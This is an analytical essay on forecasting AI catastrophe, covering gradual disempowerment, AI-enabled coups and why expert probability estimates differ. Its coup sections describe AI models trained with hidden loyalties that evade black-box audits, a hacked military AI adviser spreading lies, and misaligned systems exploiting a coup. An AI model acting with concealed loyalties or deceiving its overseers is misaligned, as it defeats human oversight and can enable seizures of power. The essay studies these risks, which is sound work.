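Culture has also depended on people to write songs, news and sermons and pass them on, so an idea that badly harmed its believers tended to run out of people to spread it. AI systems can now produce content and choose who sees it, so an idea could spread because it holds people's attention, even if it does them no good.

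Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and people have used this to win rights and services. A general strike or a mutiny can bring down a government. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did the work of officials and soldiers, a government could carry on without its citizens' cooperation. In some oil-rich states, rulers already have less reason to listen to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' money less, though Norway still needed Norwegians to run the country.

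### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive type, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative type, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated media have left people unsure what to believe. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

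Kasirzadeh's account ends with an event, which makes it easier to forecast than the first half of Christiano's. Civilisation collapses in her account, while in his it may continue to prosper without people having any say. Chin describes a third possibility, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that so many interacting disruptions would be impossible to track. She replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor society for early signs of instability. That is a sensible research programme, but she does not say how to set a threshold or which signs would show that it was near.

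### Could people still change course?

The most obvious objection is that owners and voters could change the rules. An automated company would still have human shareholders, who could spend its profits as they liked. If the economy produced more and more data centres while people went hungry, a politician could win an election by promising to change that. Critics who argue this way often expect a few people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it.

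A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* answered these points in an online discussion. He argued that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in theirs. An executive who stops a harmful practice may only lose business to rivals who continue it. Politicians, too, already leave bad conditions in place because of their incentives.

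These answers make it plausible that owners and voters would have less control than critics assume, but they don't explain how all the owners would lose their purchasing power. That would probably require something else to go wrong, such as AI systems deceiving their owners or acquiring property for themselves.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for showing society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation that AI will take over could likewise provoke mass protest or conflict long before a takeover happens.

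Jedlička's criticism is fair to Kulveit and colleagues, but applies less well to the other accounts. Christiano expects the public to demand reform, though he thinks the demands will be poorly directed. In Critch's third version, people ask governments to shut the companies down, and governments find that this would mean civil war. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. All three include resistance but expect it to fail, a claim that needs historical evidence. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either, but his point does help forecasters, because strikes and bans happen on specific dates.

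A second objection is that trustworthy AI would warn people, since anyone could ask it where current trends were leading and what to do about them. The co-author replied that much of the harm would involve no outright lies. A company can manipulate its customers with true statements, and many harms come from competition that no single user controls. Governments have also acted slowly on climate change despite decades of detailed warnings. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if AI does what its users and developers want, because people will voluntarily give it more and more power.

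These replies show that a warning might not be enough, but such AI may be able to help in more ways than they suggest. It could also help people negotiate agreements and check that others are keeping them. Much of the difficulty of acting together on climate change comes from these two tasks.

The third objection is that machines have replaced a great deal of human labour since the eighteenth century, while ordinary people in many countries have gained both income and votes. Kulveit and colleagues see AI as different because it can replace thinking as well as labour. A weaver who lost his job to a loom could move to work that no machine could do, and the factory still needed mechanics and clerks. If AI could also do the new jobs, displaced workers might have no other work to move to. Past automation can't settle this, since no earlier machine came close to doing everything. But it does suggest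 that people who see a job disappear tend to underestimate how much work remains, so the argument that AI is different depends on how complete the automation is.

### Attempts to measure reliance on AI

Researchers have begun to look for signs of the process in how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that could distort a user's view of reality, lead to value judgements that weren't really the user's own, or prompt actions that conflicted with the user's values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though the rate was higher when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of severe cases daily.

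The rate rose over the study period. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. This supports Christiano's worry about easily measured goals, because a company that trained its AI to maximise ratings could make the problem worse. But the study measured the potential for harm and couldn't follow users to see how many had really lost control of a decision.

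Anthropic has also measured how often people hand Claude a whole task instead of working through it together. The share rose from 43 per cent in the company's first report, in February 2025, to 49 per cent in its September 2025 report, then fell to 45 per cent by November. Someone who had seen only the first two figures might have predicted a steady rise. The figures cover only one company's users, and they don't distinguish delegation that gives up little influence, such as having Claude format a spreadsheet, from delegation that gives up a worrying amount, such as having it choose whom to dismiss.

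### Forecasts that no event would settle

Even a perfect measure of human influence might never show a turning point. Suppose researchers could score people's influence over their institutions, and the score fell by 3 per cent a year. After 25 years it would be down to 47 per cent of its original level (0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47), and after 50 years to 22 per cent, but no year would look much worse than the one before. If the score had a margin of error of 5 per cent, a single year's fall would be too small to detect.

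Each step may also be an improvement. A hospital that lets AI choose treatments may save lives, and going back would be cruel. As in *AI 2027*, a forecaster can't tell from rising incomes and better health whether people are losing control.

People also disagree about the end state. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought human disempowerment was fine as long as a better and smarter system took over. Another considered it a problem, but not an existential threat by itself. Mowshowitz thinks people probably wouldn't survive it for long. Whether a forecast of "disempowerment by 2060" came true would therefore depend on how the term was defined, as with "loss of control". Kulveit and colleagues also predict that the loss could be permanent, which nobody could confirm in 2060 or at any other date.

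A forecaster can avoid these arguments by asking about something that statisticians already measure:

> Will the share of US national income that goes to employees' pay be at least ten percentage points lower in 2035 than in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first full-year figures for 2035?

This question has a date, a source and a threshold, so it would almost certainly get a clear answer. It would also test one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that the economy will need less human labour.

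But the answer could be yes even if people kept their influence, for example by owning stock in the automated companies or voting for taxes that paid everyone an income. The share could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as companies with little competition raising their prices. If millions of well-paid managers spent their days approving whatever an AI recommended, people could lose their influence even though the answer was no. The question also leaves out culture and the state, and by 2035 it might already be too late to reverse the change.

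Asking how often officials overrule AI advice would come closer to measuring control, but officials might rarely overrule it either because they had stopped thinking about it or because it was usually right. Finding out what happens when they do overrule it would be more informative. If a government ordered an agency to stop using an AI system for a month, and the agency could still do its work, people would have shown that they could take back that one task.

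## A seizure of power by a few people who control AI

In this scenario, a president, a general or the head of an AI company uses AI to take control of a country with few or no human helpers. A government could also stop listening to its citizens without anyone planning it, if it no longer needed their work.

Until now, people plotting to seize power have needed many helpers. According to *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), a 1962 coup attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he couldn't win enough support in the army. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this need, even in established democracies. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025. They would beat top experts at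 strategy, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

The harm would depend heavily on how long the new ruler kept power and how far that power spread. Other officials might reverse a coup within a week. But a ruler who had replaced even his closest allies with AI might stay in power indefinitely. Forethought also warns that a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. That outcome would be an existential catastrophe under definitions that include a permanent dystopia.

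### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

An AI workforce trained to obey one person would not refuse orders the way people sometimes do. In 1973, two senior officials at the US Justice Department left their jobs rather than obey Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups.

In a military scenario from Forethought, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

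This route requires robots that can do a soldier's job, enough of them in service, and a chain of command that lets one person direct them. The plotter wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. He also wouldn't need to be planning a coup when he ordered the robots, because most leaders would like obedient staff anyway.

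### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also work for one person while appearing to serve an institution. In Forethought's account, a chief executive replaces his employees with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then does the same to the next, without any other person needing to know, until the company's systems are running military equipment.

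For this to work, AI must be able to do AI research with almost no human involvement, the executive must control that AI, and the hidden loyalty must survive the army's tests. In 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to insert such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, but expected advances in AI to make this much easier.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested whether auditors could detect secret loyalties planted in models of three sizes. Auditors who couldn't look inside the models mostly missed the loyalties, even when they knew whom the models served, but checks of the training data reliably found the samples responsible. Outside audits may therefore offer little protection unless auditors can see the training data, which an executive with something to hide would be reluctant to share.

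### Exclusive access to the strongest models

The third route requires a large gap between the AI that a few people can use and the AI available to everyone else. Forethought estimates that, if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an average American worker. Whoever had sole use of them would have an enormous workforce that would not leak information to journalists.

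*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how such a seizure of power might start. A company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to an unreleased model, and nobody checks what they do with it.

A few people who control AI might use it to hack the army's robots, if many of the robots shared the same flaws, or to build weapons in secret. In one of Forethought's stories, a government tries to break up an AI company that already owns factories full of general-purpose robots. The chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones, which he uses against military and government leaders.

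In another scenario, which doesn't involve robots, most military officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell all these officers at once that a coup has the army's support and has practically succeeded. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, so the lie could make this one succeed.

### Rivals, the law and slow procurement

Forethought thinks the risk would be much higher if only one company were developing advanced AI, because with several, competing systems could monitor each other. But one company could still overpower the others if its lead grew large enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps speeding up, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path.

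Suppose a company's capability doubles in 12 months, again in the next six and again in the next three, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival after 18 months and twice as capable after 21. If every doubling took 12 months, the leader would stay about 1.2 times as capable.

This answers the objection only if progress accelerates like that. A bigger weakness in the objection is that rival companies offer little protection against a head of state, who could demand obedience from all of his suppliers.

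The law is another barrier. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and developers could train military AI to refuse them too. Forethought recommends this, but warns that in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and that someone could feed an AI false information about recent events. Soldiers can be deceived too, but in a large group there are many people who might notice that something is wrong, whereas copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake. Requiring several people to approve a large operation would help more than a rule that exists only in the robots' training.

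Armies also take years to buy and test new equipment. Forethought expects them to be cautious with autonomous weapons, but thinks a war or an arms race could rush them. It adds that secret weapons production and the hacked adviser don't depend on armies adopting many robots. The point about the adviser is convincing, since software spreads much faster than hardware. Secret production is harder to believe, because even a factory with no workers to reveal it needs materials and electricity, which outsiders could notice.

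### What the record of coups includes

The nearest thing to a base rate comes from Powell and Thyne, who counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries from 1950 to 2010. The plotters succeeded in 227, meaning they held power for at least seven days. More than two thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas. Only 12 took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded. Most of the countries were fairly poor and had weak institutions. Coups have been rare in stable democracies and tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy.

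If the world had about 150 countries on average over those 61 years, a country had a 2.5 per cent chance of a successful coup in any given year (227 / 9,150). For Europe, with about 35 countries, the figure is 0.2 per cent. Europe had many dictatorships during the period, so even the lower rate isn't specific to rich democracies.

Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup also excludes two of the three groups Forethought worries about most. They count only illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the country's leader. Military officials fit this definition, but leaders of AI companies don't, because they are outside the state. Heads of state don't fit either, because they already lead the country, and Powell and Thyne left out 52 cases in which leaders seized extra power for themselves.

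The dataset also leaves out plots that never led to an open attempt, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. So the success rate of about 50 per cent applies only to plotters who made an open attempt. Many others must have given up or been caught while recruiting helpers. AI could let more of them make an attempt, but nobody knows how many there are.

These rates are a doubtful guide to rich democracies with advanced AI. Strong courts, a free press and professional armies are reasons to expect fewer coups there, but those institutions work because the people in them refuse to go along with a coup, and AI might change that. The low European rate is good evidence about countries with human soldiers and officials, but much weaker evidence about a country where AI does those jobs.

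### A forecast of democratic backsliding

Experts have given probabilities for a related outcome, the number of the world's ten largest economies that would be rated "authoritarian" on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these forecasts, which come from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. China and Russia were the only two with that rating at the time.

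The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at roughly two through 2040. The institute also asked for a forecast that assumed AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. On that assumption, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance of four or more authoritarian states by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance of five or more. Reaching four would mean that two of today's eight largest democracies had become authoritarian. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

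These figures can't be subtracted to find the effect of AI, because one is a typical count and the others are chances of an unusually high count. But we can turn the 25 per cent into a rough rate. If each of the eight democracies had the same independent chance of becoming authoritarian, that chance would have to be about 12 per cent:

1 − 0.88⁸ − 8 × 0.12 × 0.88⁷ ≈ 0.25.

That averages about 0.9 per cent a year for each country over 14 years, more than four times the European rate of successful coups.

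However, the question covers much more than this scenario. An elected leader could make a country authoritarian over several terms by weakening its courts and newspapers, without controlling any advanced AI. The forecast also leaves out some cases that fit the scenario. If a company executive seized power in the United States and the other democracies were unaffected, the count would rise only to three, so the 25 per cent forecast would not have come true.

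### Two kinds of precedent

A forecaster who thinks of this scenario as a coup will look at past coups, while one who thinks of it as a leader gradually escaping checks on his power will look at declining democracies, which are far more common. V-Dem (2026), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming less democratic, or "autocratizing", in 2025. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, gives the number as 44 and lists ten new cases that year, including three of the panel's eight democracies: Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

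The EIU also found that democracy deteriorated in the United States, but its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) calls full democracies "extremely stable". Democracy Without Borders reports that Angola was the only one of the 167 countries in the index to become authoritarian in 2025.

Here is what each count would imply for one country over ten years:

| What the forecaster counts | Cases | Yearly rate | Chance in ten years |
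|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coups in Europe, 1950–2010 | 4 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Successful coups worldwide, 1950–2010 | 227 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Countries that became authoritarian in 2025 | 1 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Countries that began autocratizing in 2025 | 10 | 5.6% | 44% |

The highest figure is 22 times the lowest, and none of the figures takes AI into account. The last two rows are based on a single year, and a country can't start a new decline every year, so 44 per cent is very rough. It is also too high for this scenario because a country can become less democratic without becoming a dictatorship. If one in ten declines ended in dictatorship, the ten-year chance would be about 5 per cent. But one in ten is another guess, and a forecaster who chose one in three would get about 17 per cent.

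Chin chose the 1973 coup in Chile, which ended 46 years of democratic rule, as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI. The coup shows that a long democratic history doesn't guarantee safety. But this case can't show how often coups happen, because Chin picked it for its resemblance to the scenario and left out countries where the army attempted no coup.

### Secret intentions and reactions

Even with perfect precedents, a forecaster would still have to guess what a few people want. Suppose that over the next 15 years ten people have a real opportunity to seize power with AI. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of trying and succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If each has a 1 in 500 chance, it is 2 per cent.

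Watching these people wouldn't help much in predicting a coup. A president who demands obedient AI may be planning one or may just be tired of slow officials. Forethought suspects that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to be able to, so he may not know himself whether he will try.

A frightening forecast might also persuade a legislature to buy military AI from several developers and stop any one person from commanding enough robots for a coup, as Forethought recommends. If that cut the number of opportunities from ten to five, the 18 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent. But the leaders most likely to abuse AI would have the strongest reasons to block such rules, and a general who expected a rival to seize power might seize it first.

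The plotter could also be wrong to think his AI is loyal to him. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because he has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. If misaligned systems did take power this way, forecasters would disagree about whether to call it a human coup or an AI takeover.

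## What experts' probabilities say and why they differ

Several research groups have asked large panels how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. For the years to 2030, the published answers range from 0.01 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Some individuals give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two figures can't be compared directly, because Irving's has no deadline and Williams's is conditional.

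Surveys avoid part of this problem by putting one question to everybody. But each survey asks a different question.

### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, whose fields included AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at about 2 per cent, and of it causing extinction at 0.38 per cent. The median AI expert's estimates were 12 and 3 per cent. The participants argued for months, but their forecasts hardly converged.

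In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were experts worried about AI. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

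The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. So a good deal of the dispute is about how soon things could go wrong. The estimates also depend on the definition of catastrophe. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so Christiano's prosperous world in which nobody has any real say wouldn't have counted.

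The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose democracy forecasts appear above, uses the tournament's 10 per cent threshold. Its experts aren't all AI researchers. *Wave 2* (2025), for example, reports answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank staff. In the ninth wave, held in May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3 per cent chance by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100.

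The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for conditional forecasts. The median expert's figure for 2100 is 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. Experts attribute roughly 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the first case and about two thirds in the second.

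Experts consider much smaller disasters likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who are usually less worried than experts, gave 70 per cent, and the general public gave 35 per cent. Most respondents were thinking of cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

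The same wave covered cybercrime. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Faster AI does not account for all of the difference, because the experts' figures for 2026 already differ, at $25 billion and $31 billion, though the year was nearly half over when they answered and the two scenarios describe the world of 2030. As with the forecasts about the virology test, asking experts to assume slow or rapid progress seems to have changed their other assumptions.

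### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of four leading models' answers. The table compares AIRO with the human forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity (at least 10 per cent for AIRO).

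| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

When estimates use the same definition, those for 2100 differ much less than headlines suggest, with the highest about six times the lowest. For 2030, the highest is still nearly fifty times the lowest.

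The models' figure for the next 12 months was 0.01 per cent. For the total to reach 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030, the yearly risk would have to grow more than tenfold soon after that. The models' estimates for 2050 also differed, with 1.5 per cent from Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.5 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These numbers deserve some weight because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test. But ForecastBench can only score forecasts whose outcomes are known, so it can't show how accurate forecasts for 2100 are. The four models' forecasts also aren't independent. OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic made the other two, and all four probably learned from the same public arguments, perhaps including the institute's earlier surveys. This overlap may partly explain why they agree with the worried experts of 2022.

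### 0.3 per cent against 21 per cent

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all this. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The average probability they gave for catastrophe within five years, if governments and companies carried on as usual, was 21.5 per cent for "dangerous capabilities" and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Each figure is about seventy times what LEAP's experts gave for AI as a whole.

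The estimates differ mostly because they define "catastrophe" differently. In the severity table published by MIT FutureTech, it means any one of more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, a total surveillance state, or a "global breakdown of truth and trust". LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people, so an AI-made disease on that scale would be a catastrophe by the Delphi panel's definition but fall far below LEAP's threshold. Even the Second World War, which killed roughly 3 per cent of humanity, would fall short of it.

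Cybercrime losses could reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe without a single dramatic event. On the slow-progress forecasts above, Americans would report at least $155 billion in losses from 2026 to 2030, assuming that losses never fall from one year to the next. An expert who added up all five years and attributed two thirds of the total to AI would conclude that AI had caused a catastrophe.

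Different definitions don't explain everything, though. LEAP's question about smaller disasters uses the same $100 billion and needs only 50 deaths. Experts there said that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16,

or 16 per cent for all AI risks together. That is less than the Delphi panel gave for a single risk, with a far higher bar for deaths and slightly less time. Some of the remaining difference may come from surveillance and other harms that have no price. I would expect the choice of people and of average to matter as well.

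Saeri and colleagues report means, while the LEAP figures are medians. If nine people say 2 per cent and a tenth person says 90 per cent, the median is 2 per cent and the mean is 10.8 per cent. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, where a few high answers pull up the mean. They also rated only risks in their own fields, with 34 to 163 people rating each risk, and people who choose to study a danger are likely to find it serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and say forecasters with a proven record might be better calibrated.

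### Eighteen risks at 10 per cent

The Delphi panel rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

The experts probably don't believe that a catastrophe within five years is 85 per cent likely, since few people who believed that would respond only by filling in questionnaires. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for separate outcomes into one figure, because they never asked for the joint probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated.

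They are right, because the categories overlap heavily. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, experts could count the deaths under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and perhaps also under competitive dynamics if a rushed release had made the AI available. One pandemic could then make three or four of the 18 forecasts come true. With complete overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5 per cent. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with a chance of anywhere from about one in five to near certainty.

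Overlap is less useful for explaining another result. Even assuming that governments and companies take sensible, cost-effective precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. These risks include discrimination and loss of privacy as well as weapons. The answer format may have inflated the estimates. Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and five points is a natural way to express "unlikely". An expert who meant one in a thousand would have had to assign a tenth of a point.

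If so, the ranking of the risks deserves more trust than the percentages. Saeri and colleagues call 10 per cent a reference level for comparing risks and "not an objective threshold". But they also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and that argument depends on the percentages being roughly right.

### What wording can do

An older survey shows how much wording can affect the answers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median was 5 per cent. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because people failed to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome,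 so this looks like another case of the conjunction fallacy.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public for a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5 per cent. When they gave people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds of "1 in" some number, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Few people can have a settled opinion about the risk if the form of the question changes the answers this much.

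Some surveys don't ask for a probability of catastrophe, which is easy to miss in the reporting. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on papers about AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible, and 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Alliancy's French report, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, opens with the combined two thirds and leaves out the condition about self-improvement. Researchers could also mean different things by "plausible", with one using it for a 2 per cent chance and another for 60 per cent.

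One of the survey's questions did use numbers, and more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Like the figure from the Black Hat conference, this share of respondents is not itself a probability of catastrophe. Nearly half of the respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, which is consistent with giving catastrophe a 10 per cent chance. When asked for the biggest danger of the next decade, 37.9 per cent chose misuse by people and 20.4 per cent chose AI with the wrong goals.

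UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI, and concludes that existential risk isn't the main worry for most of them. But the question measures what comes to mind first, so a researcher could name disinformation as her main worry and still put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent.

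Survey answers that look like probabilities of an outcome can instead be forecasts of other experts' opinions. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that one LEAP question asks what percentage of panellists will choose each scenario of AI progress as the best match for 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 30 per cent for rapid progress if she expected three panellists in ten to choose that scenario.

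Experts' estimates can also be misreported. In presenting AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute writes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But he told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which might include extinction but also covers many outcomes that people would survive.

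Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on its exact wording. LEAP's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this, because Anthropic had already released the models.

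### Who answers, and who declines

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company staff may know things that outsiders don't, or people who expect explosive growth may be more eager to work at these companies. Either way, a survey's result will depend on how many researchers from each group it includes.

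Some experts won't give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought it was low and the evidence very weak. A third group said too little is known to make an estimate. A median leaves out this group, although their answer is also a substantive view.

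Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, so a wide range of outcomes would remain even if the panel agreed completely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's short list of conditions comes from a 2021 report in which he estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

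| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
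| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The method shows where people disagree, because a reader who rejects only the number in the fifth row can replace it with her own. But the total is sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five rows raises it to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 per cent. Nobody can justify choosing 40 per cent over 50 for a question like the one in the third row, so the estimate should cover at least that range.

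In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Raising the probabilities in the third and fifth rows from 40 to 56 per cent would be enough to produce that increase. Reviewers of the argument differed much more widely. The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability at 0.00002 per cent, Kokotajlo at 65 per cent and Soares at more than 77 per cent.

Critics say this method produces low answers almost automatically. People rarely give any step more than 90 per cent, and they struggle to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth row, for example, AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and an estimator still picturing today's world will overestimate how easy it would be to recover. The criticism is fair, but a low answer isn't inevitable, since six steps at 90 per cent each still multiply to 53 per cent. The table also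 covers only AI that seeks power, so the risk of a pandemic caused by terrorists using AI would have to be added separately.

### Can track records settle it?

In 2025 the institute scored the 2022 tournament forecasts that had come due. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

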